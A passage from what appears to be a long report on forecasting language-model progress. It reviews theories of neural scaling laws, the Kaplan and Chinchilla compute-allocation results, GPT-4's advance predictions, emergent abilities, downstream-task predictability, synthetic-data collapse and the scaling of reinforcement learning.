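The error of a straight-line approximation grows as s², and the loss grows as the square of the error, so the loss is proportional to s⁴, or N^(−4/d). In 53 dimensions, halving the width of the regions would take 2⁵³ (about nine quadrillion) times as many parameters. Sharma and Kaplan think this is why the power law continues smoothly over so many orders of magnitude.

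The formula worked well for networks trained to imitate other networks whose number of inputs they controlled, but not for GPT-type language models. The language models' exponent of 0.076 implies about 53 dimensions, but they measured at least 90. This doesn't refute the theory, which only requires the exponent to be at least 4/d. But with 90 dimensions that minimum is 0.044, which is too loose to help a forecaster much. They also measured d inside networks that were already trained, so even a perfect match would not have been an advance prediction.

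Bahri, Dyer and colleagues (2021) found in *Explaining Neural Scaling Laws* that when only one input, data or model size, is scarce, its exponent is proportional to 1/d and so depends on the dataset. The plentiful input (for model size, the network's width) has an exponent of 1 whatever the dataset, but increasing it only brings the loss closer to a limit set by the scarce input. For example, if a small model already has ample text, ten times as much will remove about 90% of the gap between its loss and the best loss possible at its size, and more text after that will hardly help. *Scaling and renormalization in high-dimensional regression* (2024) stresses that both exponents apply at once, to different inputs, rather than in separate phases. A forecaster who measured an exponent while data and models were growing together could not rely on it if one of them ran short. Bahri and colleagues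 confirmed the link to dimension on artificial data but called it "less clear" on standard image datasets.

In *A Solvable Model of Neural Scaling Laws* (2022), Maloney, Roberts and Sully studied a model simple enough that they could calculate its loss exactly. The model's features are random and fixed, and training only changes how they are combined. The data vary a lot in a few directions and progressively less in the others, following a power law. The loss then follows a joint scaling law for parameters and data, even though the model never learns any features.

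A fourth explanation is superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has dimensions, so their representations overlap and interfere. In *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (2025), Liu, Liu and Gore found that superposition can make the loss fall as a power of model size for data with a wide range of structures. If superposition is the main cause in real models, the power law may depend little on the frequencies of words or skills.

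### Computing the exponent from text

In *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language*, Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues (2026) claim to have the first theory that predicts a scaling exponent for modern language models trained on natural text. The theory uses two statistics of the text and applies when data is the scarce input.

One is how much context helps. A reader who has seen the last n tokens is less uncertain about the next one than a reader who has seen fewer. The average uncertainty H_n falls towards a limit H_∞ as n grows:

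H_n − H_∞ ∝ n^(−γ)

This is a form of Hilberg's law, a hypothesis from 1990 about how the unpredictability of text declines with its length. (Cagnetta and colleagues note that Dębowski has linked it to Zipf's law, through an artificial model in which Zipf-distributed tokens give a power law in the loss, but they consider the construction highly stylised.)

The other statistic is how quickly the association between two tokens weakens with the distance between them, which they find to be roughly n^(−β). A training set of D tokens also contains chance associations, with a typical strength of D^(−1/2). The model cannot learn from a real association that is weaker than this noise, so the greatest useful distance n* is the one at which the two are equal:

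n*^(−β) ∝ D^(−1/2), so n* ∝ D^(1/(2β))

If the model quickly learns to make good use of everything within that distance, its remaining reducible loss is the uncertainty that longer context would have removed. Putting n* into the formula for context gives:

reducible loss ∝ D^(−γ/(2β))

Cagnetta and colleagues tested this on short stories written by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 (TinyStories) and on Wikipedia articles (WikiText). They trained models on increasing amounts of each dataset and fitted the exponent to the results, first using the five smallest amounts and then adding larger ones.

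| | TinyStories | WikiText |
|---|---|---|
| γ | 0.325 | 0.265 |
| β | 0.88 | 0.94 |
| Predicted exponent, γ/(2β) | 0.185 ± 0.013 | 0.141 ± 0.025 |
| Measured, five smallest amounts | 0.177 to 0.195 | 0.132 to 0.155 |
| Measured, all amounts in the fit | 0.149 to 0.175 | 0.147 to 0.161 |

The predicted exponents agree well with the measured ones, much better than Sharma and Kaplan's did for language. They imply that ten times the data leaves about 65% of the reducible loss on TinyStories and 72% on WikiText. But on TinyStories the measured exponent falls as larger datasets enter the fit, and with nine or more of them the central prediction is too high, though the uncertainty ranges still overlap. This may be because the useful distance is approaching the longest context the model can take in, where Cagnetta and colleagues expect the theory to fail. The predicted range for the WikiText exponent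 is also wide for forecasting, since halving the reducible loss would take about 390 times the data at the low end and about 65 times at the high end.

A more demanding test uses the loss at each context length separately. Cagnetta and colleagues plot these losses against the amount of data and get a different curve for each context length. When they rescale the axes by n^γ and n^(2β), as the theory prescribes, the curves fall almost exactly onto one another, which is unlikely to happen by chance. The one exception is a LLaMA-style model trained on TinyStories. Its curves line up best with a β of about 0.65, well below the 0.88 measured from the text, although its overall exponent is still compatible with the prediction.

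### How many parameters were left free

Cagnetta and colleagues say their theory has no free parameters, and this is true of the formula, which leaves nothing to adjust once γ and β are known. They obtain β by counting pairs of tokens, without using a model. They cannot obtain γ by counting, because there are far too many possible contexts, so they estimate it from the losses of the model trained on the largest dataset. Using the theory therefore requires training a good model first. The test is still not circular, because they use how one model's loss varies with context length to predict how the losses of many models vary with the amount of data. They also get similar values of γ from quite different architectures.

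They also had to choose which stretch of each curve to fit. For TinyStories, they estimated γ from the first 16 context lengths. For WikiText, they used only the first three, and they estimated β from distances up to 32 tokens because the association weakens at a different rate beyond that. They explain these choices and none looks unreasonable, but with so few points, a slightly different choice could change the result.

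It might be possible to predict the exponent without neural networks. Cagnetta and colleagues cite a 2016 study that estimated γ at 0.23 by compressing text, mostly news articles. Combined with WikiText's β, that would give an exponent of about 0.12, just below the one they measured. The comparison is only suggestive, because the 2016 study used different text and counted characters instead of tokens. A proper first-principles test would measure both statistics on one corpus without a neural network and publish the predicted exponent before any model is trained.

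The formula also assumes that the network learns to use nearby tokens faster than more data lets it use distant ones, in which case the exponent depends only on the text. Cagnetta and colleagues confirmed this for context lengths up to 12 in one GPT-2-style model, but expect it to fail for shallow networks, which would improve more slowly. A forecaster therefore cannot tell from the text alone whether a new architecture will follow the formula.

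The experiments are also small, and the useful distance reached only a few tens of tokens. The largest current models train on trillions of tokens and can take in more than 100,000 at a time. Cagnetta and colleagues present it as an open question whether the theory holds at that scale.

### Many theories with the same curve

A power law in the loss is weak evidence for any one of these theories, because skill frequencies, geometry, random features and superposition all produce one. Cagnetta and colleagues point to another case, *On the origin of neural scaling laws* (2026), in which Barkeshli, Alfarano and Gromov found power-law scaling on data with no explicit power law in it, such as random walks on graphs. The survey *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (2024) lists at least three distinct explanations of the data-dependent exponents and describes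 the causes as poorly understood. *Beyond Scaling Curves* (2025) also describes it as unclear how such theories apply to large language models.

The power-law shape of learning curves rules out some assumptions about the data. Hutter's equally common items don't produce a power law, and *Learning curves theory for hierarchically compositional data with power-law distributed features* (2025) describes artificial data, built from nested rules, on which the learning curve is S-shaped. But choosing among the theories that do give a power law requires comparing their exponents.

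These theories are hard to tell apart using language models because their predictions are so close. If the exponent for parameters is a, the quantization model predicts that the exponent for data is a/(1+a), while Bahri and colleagues' linear models predict that it is also a. The parameter exponent for the Pythia language models is 0.083, which gives a data exponent of 0.077 under the quantization model. After a tenfold increase in data, 84% of the reducible loss would remain according to the quantization model and 83% according to the linear models. Michaud and colleagues compared the quantization model's prediction with exponents from many earlier studies and found the results too messy to support or contradict it.

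Several of the mechanisms could operate together. *Neural Scaling Laws Rooted in the Data Distribution* (2024) proposes a model of data that gives the quantization exponents under some conditions and geometric ones under others. The slower process determines the exponent, so if a network fits the detail within each skill quickly, the exponent depends on the supply of new skills, and otherwise it depends on the geometry. A blog post, *investigating neural scaling laws emerging from deep data*, tested a derived exponent on synthetic data with a method that copies the nearest known example, and found 0.49 where the theory gave 0.5. This is a useful check on the derivation, but it doesn't show that real text has the assumed structure.

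### Constants, limits and skills

The exponent doesn't determine the other two numbers in the scaling formula, the multiplying constant and the irreducible loss. Sharma and Kaplan point out that LSTMs, an older kind of network, and transformers, the kind behind today's language models, have similar exponents but losses that differ by a constant factor. At an exponent of 0.076, reducing the constant by 20% lowers the loss as much as using 19 times the parameters, so a forecaster who knew the exponent exactly could still miss most of the gain from a better architecture.

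Cagnetta and colleagues answer with an analogy from physics, where very different materials can share the same exponents near a phase transition while their other constants differ. They suggest that many deep architectures may likewise share exponents, which theory can explain, and differ in constants. If so, few improvements would be scale-dependent, and effective compute would be a fair measure of them. Some theorists are now starting to study the constants. *Emergent phases of superposition* (2026) cites a June 2026 paper by Liu and Gore subtitled "If Exponents Are Fixed, Time to Understand Coefficients".

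The theories are less informative about where improvement stops. They generally take the irreducible loss as given. Cagnetta and colleagues do not estimate it in their experiments, because they fit straight lines on logarithmic axes without subtracting an irreducible loss. Sharma and Kaplan think a power law could end early if the data run out, or if a model has to start resolving finer structure in extra dimensions. Cagnetta and colleagues suggest that the statistics of a dataset may fundamentally limit the performance of language models trained on it. But they note that convolutional networks, which are common in image recognition, learn faster than transformers on some artificial hierarchical data. An undiscovered architecture might therefore have a larger exponent on real text too.

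All of these results concern loss, but the quantization model has the most direct link to downstream performance. Michaud and colleagues suggest that one could forecast an ability by estimating how often that ability would help predict the training text. In their model, a skill that is one tenth as common takes ten times as much data to learn. An ability that depends on one skill, or on several of similar frequency, should appear suddenly, while one that depends on skills of very different frequencies should improve gradually.

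To apply this calculation to one of METR's eight-hour programming tasks, a forecaster would need to know which skills the task requires and how common each one is. The skills that Michaud and colleagues have identified are about as simple as continuing a number sequence or putting a comma after "one day". The calculation also covers only pretraining. In reinforcement learning, developers choose the tasks that a model practises, so a skill's frequency in ordinary text no longer determines how much the model practises it.

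## Training experiments that predict loss and skills

Developers cannot yet derive reliable exponents for current models from theory, so they measure them. In a scaling study, they fix the architecture, the mix of text and the training procedure, then train many small models that differ in size and amount of training text. They fit a formula to the final losses and use it to predict the loss of a much larger model. They need such predictions because they can usually afford only one attempt at the largest runs.

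### Why Kaplan and Chinchilla gave different advice

Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020) made scaling laws well known with an OpenAI study, *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*. They trained transformers with 768 to 1.5 billion parameters on up to 23 billion tokens of web text. When only one input was scarce, the loss fell as a power of that input. The exponent for parameters was 0.076 (the figure that Sharma and Kaplan tried to derive from geometry), so doubling the parameters cut the loss by about 5%. The exponent was 0.095 for data, and 0.050 for compute divided in the best way between parameters and data. The network's shape hardly mattered, since a model with 6 very wide layers came within 3% of the loss of one with 48 narrower layers.

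Developers most wanted to know how to divide a larger compute budget between a bigger model and more text. Kaplan and colleagues recommended using most of it to make the model bigger. With ten times the compute, the model should be about 5.5 times as large and train on 1.8 times as much text. Developers largely followed this advice and trained models of 175, 280 and 530 billion parameters on roughly 300 billion tokens each.

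Two years later, Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues at DeepMind reached a different answer in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022). They trained over 400 models with 70 million to 16 billion parameters and found that model size and the amount of training text should grow in equal proportion. Ten times the compute should go into a model about 3.2 times larger, trained on about 3.2 times as much text.

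Much of the disagreement came from the learning rate, which sets how much each training step changes the weights. It normally shrinks during a run, and the loss reaches its best value only when that schedule is complete. Kaplan and colleagues gave every model the same long schedule and used the loss partway through a run to estimate what a shorter run would achieve. These estimates were too high, because a short run with its own schedule would have reached a lower loss. The error was largest at small budgets, where runs are short, and it made smaller models trained for longer look like the better choice there. As a result, the best model size seemed to rise more steeply with budget than it should have.

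Model size also mattered. Many of Kaplan's models had fewer than 100 million parameters, while most of Hoffmann's had more than 500 million. Hoffmann and colleagues found that the curve of lowest loss against compute bends slightly even on logarithmic axes, though they left this bend out of their own formula. Because of the bend, a line fitted to the smallest models gives different predictions from one fitted to the largest.

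DeepMind compared the two rules directly by training one model of each recommended size with 10²¹ FLOP. The 2.8-billion-parameter model recommended by its own rule beat the 4.7-billion-parameter model recommended by Kaplan's. DeepMind then trained Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model, on 1.4 trillion tokens. Chinchilla used about as much compute as the company's earlier 280-billion-parameter model, Gopher, and scored over 7 points higher on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects. The smaller experiment is a fairer comparison of the rules, because Chinchilla also used a better optimiser (the algorithm that adjusts the weights) than Gopher and stored its weights more precisely.

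### Working through the Chinchilla formula

Hoffmann and colleagues summarised their runs in a formula for the loss of a model with N parameters trained on D tokens:

L = 1.69 + 406.4/N^0.34 + 410.7/D^0.28

The N term is the loss caused by the model's limited size, and the D term is the loss caused by limited training text. For Chinchilla, N^0.34 is about 4,870 and D^0.28 is about 2,520, so the two terms are 0.083 and 0.163, and the predicted loss is 1.94. The table shows the same calculation for Gopher and for a hypothetical model with ten times Chinchilla's parameters and text, with compute counted as six operations per parameter per token.

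| | Compute (FLOP) | Loss from limited size | Loss from limited text | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gopher | 5.0 × 10²³ | 0.052 | 0.251 | 1.99 |
| Chinchilla | 5.9 × 10²³ | 0.083 | 0.163 | 1.94 |
| Ten times both | 5.9 × 10²⁵ | 0.038 | 0.086 | 1.81 |

According to the formula, training on too little text raised Gopher's loss by more than its size lowered it. The imaginary model, with a hundred times Chinchilla's compute, has half the reducible loss (0.124 instead of 0.247), but its total loss is only 6% lower.

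The remaining 1.69 is the irreducible loss, which Hoffmann and colleagues interpret as the entropy of natural text, the average uncertainty that even a perfect predictor would have about the next token. A loss of 1.94 means that the model gives the correct token a geometric average probability of about 14%. The imaginary model would reach 16%, and a perfect predictor 18%.

Researchers estimate the irreducible loss by extending the fitted curve to an infinitely large model trained on infinite text. Nobody has measured it directly, and the estimate is very sensitive to errors in the fit. The irreducible loss also depends on the text and on how software splits that text into tokens.

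The published constants turned out to contain such errors. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, recovered the results of 240 of the runs from the positions and colours of dots in one of Hoffmann's charts. Their new fit was:

L = 1.8172 + 482.01/N^0.3478 + 2085.43/D^0.3658

They traced the difference to two mistakes. Hoffmann and colleagues had rounded the data exponent from 0.2849 to 0.28, which inflates the data term by about 13% for a training set of 100 billion tokens. Their fitting program had also stopped before it found the best constants, because it averaged the errors instead of summing them. One of the lead authors later confirmed this. The early stop also explained their confidence intervals, which were so narrow that they would have required about 600,000 training runs.

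The corrected formula removes a contradiction in the original paper. The published constants imply a best ratio of about 70 tokens per parameter, but Chinchilla used 20, in line with Hoffmann's two other methods of analysis. The new constants also give about 20.

The correction to the losses in the table is modest. The new formula gives 1.97 for Chinchilla and 1.89 for the model ten times larger in both respects. The correction to the floor is much larger relative to the loss left to remove. Besiroglu and colleagues put the floor at 1.82, with a standard error of 0.03, so the old formula's prediction of 1.81 for the larger model is slightly below the new floor. Two fits to largely the same runs can therefore give similar losses near the data but different floors.

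Even an exact minimum for loss would not set a limit on a model's abilities, because a skill that matters for one token in a million barely changes the average loss, however valuable the skill is.

The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) stresses that the ratio of 20 only minimises training loss for a fixed training budget. Developers now deliberately train small models on far more text than this ratio implies, because small models are cheaper to run once trained. A forecaster who assumes a ratio of 20 will therefore misjudge many real models.

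### Predicting GPT-4 in advance

The *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes two predictions that OpenAI made before GPT-4 was finished. To predict the final loss, OpenAI fitted a power law with an irreducible term to the losses of smaller models, which were trained with at most one ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute. It made the prediction shortly after the main run began, without using partial results, and tested it on internal code that was not in the training data. The final loss was very close to the prediction.

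The other prediction concerned a skill, writing short Python functions that pass a set of tests. The problems came from a benchmark called HumanEval, and the small models used at most a thousandth of GPT-4's compute. OpenAI did not extrapolate the pass rate itself. It used the average of its negative logarithm, which followed a power law:

−average of log(pass rate) = α · C^(−k)

C is again the training compute, and α and k are fitted constants. The logarithm makes very low pass rates informative. A rise from 0.1% to 1% would be almost invisible on an ordinary chart of scores, but on a logarithmic scale it is as large as a rise from 10% to 100%.

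OpenAI set aside the 15 hardest problems and sorted the rest into six groups by difficulty. It reports that its predictions were very accurate for the one group whose results it shows and almost as good for the other five, except that GPT-4 did worse than predicted on the easiest group.

OpenAI registered these forecasts before it knew the results, which is rare in this literature. But the method works only for problems that every model in the study solves at least once in many attempts, so it could not have predicted an ability that the small models lacked altogether. OpenAI also withheld GPT-4's size and training compute, so outsiders cannot repeat the calculation.

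The report includes one case where simple extrapolation fails. On a task called Hindsight Neglect, earlier models had done worse as they grew, but GPT-4 reversed the trend, so extrapolating from the smaller models would have predicted a change in the wrong direction.

FriendliAI's *About Delphi* describes one model from a later, freely available series. It cites the study behind the series, by Will Held and the Marin Community, which according to its title extrapolated loss 300 times past the fit. The models were trained with one recipe at many levels of compute, so other researchers can use them to test their own forecasting methods.

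### Do abilities appear suddenly?

Predicting skills from loss is much less reliable than predicting loss itself. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) defined an ability as emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it. They concluded that nobody could predict such abilities simply by extrapolating the performance of smaller models. On several tasks, scores stayed near chance across a wide range of model sizes and then rose steeply.

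In 2023, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, answered that the way researchers score the task often creates the jump. Suppose a model must write an answer of L tokens and gets credit only if every token is right. If it gets each token right with probability p, and errors are independent, then:

chance of full credit = p^L

| Chance of getting each token right | 5-token answer | 20-token answer |
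|---|---|---|
| 50% | 3% | 0.0001% |
| 70% | 17% | 0.08% |
| 90% | 59% | 12% |
| 99% | 95% | 82% |

The left-hand column rises gradually, but the score on 20-token answers stays near zero until the model gets most tokens right. A test with a few hundred questions would show no progress between the top two rows.

Schaeffer and colleagues tested this account on models from the GPT-3 family doing arithmetic. When they counted how many digits were wrong, instead of requiring a perfect answer, performance improved smoothly with size. When they kept the strict scoring but used many more questions, even the smallest models did better than chance. They also examined BIG-Bench, a large collection of tasks on which others had reported emergence. More than 92% of the reported cases used one of two scoring rules, which gave credit only if the answer matched the right one exactly or if the model's top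 choice in a multiple-choice question was correct.

Errors on neighbouring tokens are not independent, as Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge, so the formula is only an approximation. The survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) also questions part of their BIG-Bench analysis, which counted a case as possible emergence only above a very strict threshold. That criticism doesn't affect the arithmetic experiments, which seem to me the strongest part of the argument.

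Other experiments found jumps that smooth scoring did not remove. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) plots exam results against pretraining loss instead of model size. Performance stayed flat until the loss fell below a certain value, then improved. The turning point was the same when the researchers measured the probability that models assigned to the right answer. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) describes models that differed only in the random numbers used to start and order their training. Their results on an addition task fell into two clusters, even with a continuous measure. Since developers usually train only one model at the largest scale, some apparent jumps could be partly due to luck.

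The overview *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) concludes that scoring rules explain some reported jumps but not all. Showing that a smoother measure exists is also not enough for a forecaster. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) points out that people often care about the abrupt measure, and that researchers may identify the smooth one only after the jump. Whether a program runs is an example of an abrupt measure, because one wrong character can stop it from running, however likely the model was to get the other characters right.

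### How often task scores follow a predictable curve

Forecasts from loss can fail in ways other than emergence. In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) re-examined 46 tasks from a 2024 study by Gadre and colleagues to see whether scores followed a curve that becomes a straight line once the loss is suitably transformed. Scores did so on only 18 tasks (39%). On the other 28, scores fell with scale, changed direction, jumped, were very noisy or showed no trend.

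The result also depended on seemingly minor choices. To compare models trained on different text, researchers must measure their losses on some common text. Which training set looked better on CoQA, a reading task, depended on whether that common text was web pages or computer code. Lourie and colleagues also compared ten tasks used in two separate projects, and show three whose trends differed between the projects. Scores on a test of common-sense questions rose smoothly in one project but changed direction in the other, which offered fewer answer choices.

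The 39% is therefore not a fixed property of language models. In one of the three cases, a trend became visible only when the models covered a wider range of losses. Lourie and colleagues accept that some of the other irregular tasks might also become predictable with more models or better measurement. But a forecaster cannot assume that a task will scale predictably just because the loss does.

Multiple-choice scores are hard to predict, according to *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (2024), because a forecaster has to predict the probabilities a model gives to the wrong answers as well as the right one. Suppose a smaller model gives the right option a probability of 30% and a wrong one 25%, while a larger model gives them 40% and 45%. The larger model has a lower loss on the right answer, but it chooses the wrong option and scores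 zero on the question.

### Newer methods and their errors

Several recent methods try to predict task scores more directly. *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (2025) fits a power law between training compute and the logarithm of accuracy, without predicting loss first. The simple version holds when the ratio of tokens to parameters is fixed, and an extended version allows the ratio to vary.

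*Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) replaces the formula with a neural network that learns from the training histories of many public models. Given a model's accuracy so far and its losses on individual tokens, the network predicts its later accuracy. Across 66 tasks, the average error was 1.99 percentage points, compared with 3.56 for a standard S-shaped curve. The method is useful for deciding whether to continue a run, but it works only after training has begun.

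*Hinted Scaling Laws* (van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues, 2026) extrapolates the furthest. Because small models can score zero on a test, it makes the test easier by giving them hints. A hint may be the opening of a worked solution, the whole solution with some words hidden, or a stronger "teacher" model's influence on each token the model writes. Even weak models then get some answers right, and accuracy rises smoothly as the hints give more help.

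They fit one curve to compute and hints together. Without the terms that set its floor and ceiling, it is:

accuracy = 1 / (1 + e^(−(β₁C + β₂H + β₃)))

Here C is the base-10 logarithm of training compute and H is the amount of help. If β₁ were 2 and β₂ were 8, revealing half the solution (H = 0.5) would add 4 to the sum in the exponent, the same as a hundredfold increase in compute. Small models' results with hints can therefore help predict how larger models will do without hints. To forecast a larger model's score on the test without hints, the researchers enter its compute and set H to zero.

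Van Adrichem and colleagues tried this on the Delphi models and GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. They used models trained with at most 10²⁰ FLOP to predict the score of a model trained with 10²³ FLOP. Their prediction was within 3 points of the actual score, 25.9%. A standard curve fitted to the same small models gave a prediction 13 points too low. The table compares the main results.

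| Forecast | Compute of the largest model used in the fit, relative to the target | Error |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4's loss (OpenAI) | 1/10,000 | Very small, no figure given |
| GPT-4's coding pass rate (OpenAI) | 1/1,000 | Small for most groups of problems |
| GSM8K with hints (van Adrichem and colleagues) | 1/1,000 | Under 3 points |
| GSM8K without hints, same models | 1/1,000 | 13 points |
| GSM8K without hints, larger models added | 1/10 | 12 points |

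Hints reduced the median error from 21 points to 4.3 across several model families and three tests. This is a large improvement, but the forecasts were made after the target models already existed, and van Adrichem and colleagues chose the shape of their curve after seeing how accuracy varied across the whole series. Their most accurate forecast also relied on a teacher that was given the worked solution. Neither a solution nor a capable teacher may be available for a task that nobody has solved. The Delphi target also used about a thousand times less compute than the largest current training runs.

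### One recipe at a time

Researchers can isolate the effect of a single input in a scaling study because they set the inputs themselves. If two models differ only in size, any difference in their loss is due to size, apart from random variation between runs. Researchers cannot isolate these effects by comparing the test scores of commercial models, because a new release usually differs from the last one in size, data, algorithms and post-training.

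The conclusion applies only to the training recipe the researchers held fixed. Kaplan and Hoffmann both trained transformers on text, but a different learning-rate schedule was enough to change the advice on model size. The Delphi models have had no post-training, so their curve can't be used to estimate what reinforcement learning would add. Hoffmann and colleagues wrote that future training methods should aim to increase the exponents in their formula.

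Researchers can compare training recipes by using each one to train a series of small models. *Signal and Noise* (2025) describes a way to check whether such comparisons hold for larger models. Researchers train a small and a large model on each of two datasets, then see whether the dataset that produces the better small model also produces the better large one. If it does, a developer can choose between the datasets by training only small models. An improvement that helps only at large scale would fail this check, and a developer who relied on small runs might discard it.

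The comparison also works only if both recipes already exist. In 2022, a developer could have used Chinchilla's formula to estimate the loss of a similar model trained with a hundred times the compute. But extra runs with that recipe, however many, would not have shown how much models would gain from learning to reason at length before answering.

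## Experiments with generated data and reinforcement learning

The models in those scaling studies learned mostly from text people wrote. Developers now also use synthetic data, partly because the stock of human writing is limited. Forecasters who reason from causes have to decide whether to count synthetic data as new data. It may not qualify, because a model that trains on its own answers without feedback on which are right cannot correct its mistakes.

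### Where new information can come from

One way to add information to model-generated data is to check the answers with software. *Will we have AGI by 2030?*, a guide from the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, describes the simplest version. A model attempts 100,000 mathematics problems, software discards the wrong answers, and the next model trains on the rest. If the model solves 20% of the problems, the developer gets 20,000 worked solutions. The model wrote all of them, but the software identified which of its attempts were right.

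Extra computation can find answers that the model would usually miss. If a model solves a problem on 5% of attempts, 16 attempts produce at least one solution 56% of the time (1 − 0.95¹⁶). Training on the successes raises the success rate, and the next round of attempts can then solve harder problems. Training also lets the next model skip much of the computation needed to find these answers, even though that computation, strictly speaking, adds no information because the answers already followed from the problems.

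When a model interacts with an environment, the response can supply facts that were in neither the model nor the problem, such as the error from a crashed program or an unfamiliar document from a search. In *From AGI to ASI* (2026), Genewein, Franklin and colleagues at Google DeepMind suggest that such interaction data, from simulations and the real world, may overcome a shortage of good training text fairly smoothly.

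DeepMind's AlphaZero, which learned chess and Go by playing against itself, used all three sources. For each position, its network suggested moves and estimated who would win. A search then explored many continuations and usually found a better move than the network's first suggestion. After each game, training adjusted the network to predict the search's choices and the winner, which made the next search stronger. The rules determined the winner, and the opponent improved at the same rate as the learner. According to Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race*, AlphaZero mastered chess in four hours of training. Few other activities have exact rules, a clear result and a simulator that can run them millions of times.

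### Training on generated text

Ordinary prose has no such checker. *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov et al., 2024) trained a series of models, each on the output of the one before. The models deteriorated, losing the rarer kinds of content first. *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (Gerstgrasser et al., 2024) avoided the collapse by keeping the original data and adding each generation's output to it.

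A toy calculation shows why this makes such a difference. Suppose a "model" only estimates an average from a batch of samples, then generates a new batch of the same size around its estimate. Sampling error from one batch gives the estimate an expected squared error of v. If each generation sees only the latest batch, the errors add up. If it sees every batch so far, the latest makes up only 1/g of the data at generation g, so its squared error counts for 1/g²:

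error when replacing = g · v

error when accumulating = v · (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/g²) < 1.65v

If the original human data alone gives an error of v, then after 100 generations the error is 100v when each generation's data replaces the previous data, and about 1.63v when the data accumulates. Accumulating data never brings the error below v. Keeping the human data prevents collapse in this example, but the generated data adds nothing useful because nobody checked it.

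Later results are more mixed, because developers rarely use generated text this naively. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) says that, with current methods, purely synthetic data often does worse than a mixture that includes some human writing. Text generated by a stronger model can still be new to the model that learns from it. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) found in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* that training on a stronger model's reasoning can give a weaker model reasoning patterns it lacked.

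The effect of training on generated data also seems to depend on how well the model that produces the data matches the model being trained. Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, trained two models on 40,000 mathematics solutions by a larger Qwen model, keeping only solutions that passed a check. One, a smaller Qwen model, improved on some knowledge and planning tasks but got worse in many other areas. The other, Google's Gemma, is from a different model family and got worse in every area they tested outside mathematics.

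### Fitting a curve to reinforcement learning

RL uses both correct and incorrect attempts, raising the probability of the first and lowering that of the second. To forecast its returns, Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, measured how the share of problems solved, R, grows with RL compute, C. They fitted an S-curve:

R = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^B)

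R₀ is the starting score and A is the ceiling. C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half of its eventual gain, and B sets how steeply the curve climbs. Suppose R₀ is 20%, A is 60%, B is 1 and C_mid is 10,000 GPU-hours (hours on one graphics processor). The model then scores 40% after 10,000 GPU-hours, 50% after 30,000 and 56% after 90,000. Tripling the compute again adds less than 3 points.

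The study used more than 400,000 GPU-hours. Its longest run trained an 8-billion-parameter model on mathematics problems for 100,000 GPU-hours. Khatri and colleagues fitted the curve to the first 50,000 GPU-hours, leaving out the unstable start, and it closely predicted the rest. A curve fitted to a larger model's first 16,000 GPU-hours similarly predicted its score at 45,000.

These forecasts extrapolated to only two or three times the compute, whereas OpenAI predicted GPT-4's loss from models with at most one ten-thousandth of its compute. In the invented example above, the score rises by only 3 points between 50,000 and 100,000 hours, so a large forecasting error would be unlikely. The test problems also came from the same collection as the training problems. Khatri and colleagues report that scores on a separate mathematics competition rose too, but they did not try to determine how far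 the gains carry over to other tasks.

The ceiling A depends on the training method, so it is not a limit on RL in general. Using more precise numbers in one part of the calculation raised A from 0.52 to 0.61, while identical runs varied by only about 0.02. Letting the model write up to 32,000 tokens instead of 14,000 slowed its early progress but raised its ceiling. A larger model had a much higher ceiling and overtook the 8-billion-parameter model with a sixth of the RL compute. Some methods that looked better in short runs had lower ceilings, so a developer who compared only early scores would have chosen one with a lower ceiling.

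The training problems can affect whether a ceiling is visible. Cheng and colleagues fitted two RL runs with both an S-curve and a straight line, which has no ceiling, against the logarithm of compute. Both fitted very well (average R² above 0.99). When they continued training to nearly twice the compute, the run trained only on mathematics stayed closer to the straight line, but the one trained on mathematics and code levelled off. Predictions were reliable for mathematics and average scores, but less reliable for coding and planning.

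### How much a model learns from one reward

In *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025), an essay for the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, Toby Ord argues that RL gives a model very little to learn from. In pretraining, by contrast, a model can learn something from every token of text. Ord calculates that choosing one token from a vocabulary of 50,000 to 100,000 takes about 16 bits, and that a well-trained model, which can already predict much of the text, still gets about 3 bits from each token.

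In RL with a pass-or-fail reward, a model may write 10,000 tokens to learn at most one bit, and it learns that much only if it succeeds half the time. At a success rate of 10% or 90%, the result provides 0.47 bits, and at 1% or 99%, only 0.08. Pre-training provides three bits per token, or 30,000 times as much as one bit per 10,000 tokens. For a task that takes a million tokens, the ratio is 3 million. Ord estimates that, overall, RL provides 1,000 to 1,000,000 times less information than pre-training for the same computation.

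Ord calls these figures upper bounds on what a model could learn, since it may not absorb all the available information. Scoring partial success could provide more than one bit, and the bits from RL may be more useful than those from pretraining, which teaches much that is of little value, such as the exact wording of a hasty online comment. Ord suggests that getting so little information from RL mainly limits the breadth of a model's abilities. DeepMind's game-playing programs became superhuman at individual games, but training on one Atari game usually made it harder to learn another, and an agent that was superhuman at Go could not play noughts and crosses against a child.

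The argument also doesn't by itself imply that returns to RL diminish quickly. A constant 10,000-fold disadvantage would shift the curve of performance against the logarithm of compute to the right without flattening it. The curve would flatten only if the information gained per unit of compute kept falling during training, which could happen if developers moved to longer and longer tasks.

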